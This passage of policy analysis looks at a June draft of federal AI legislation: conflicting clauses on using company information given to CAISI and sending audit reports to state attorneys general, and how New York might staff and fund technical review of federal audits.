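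The June draft created another problem for states because its provisions seemed to conflict. One clause barred any government from using information a company gives CAISI to regulate the activity described in that information. Other clauses sent audit reports to attorneys general so that they could sue. A court would probably try to reconcile these provisions, but a developer could delay a case for months by arguing over them.

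Joint enforcement works well with a federal floor and would give states better evidence than they have now, but they would still need staff who can understand it. The June draft preserved state laws "supporting" the attorney general's new role, which could include a law creating a small technical team. New York could move DIGIT's specialists into the attorney general's office to read federal audits, though it might have to pay them from the General Fund if developers persuaded a court that federal law had displaced the levy.
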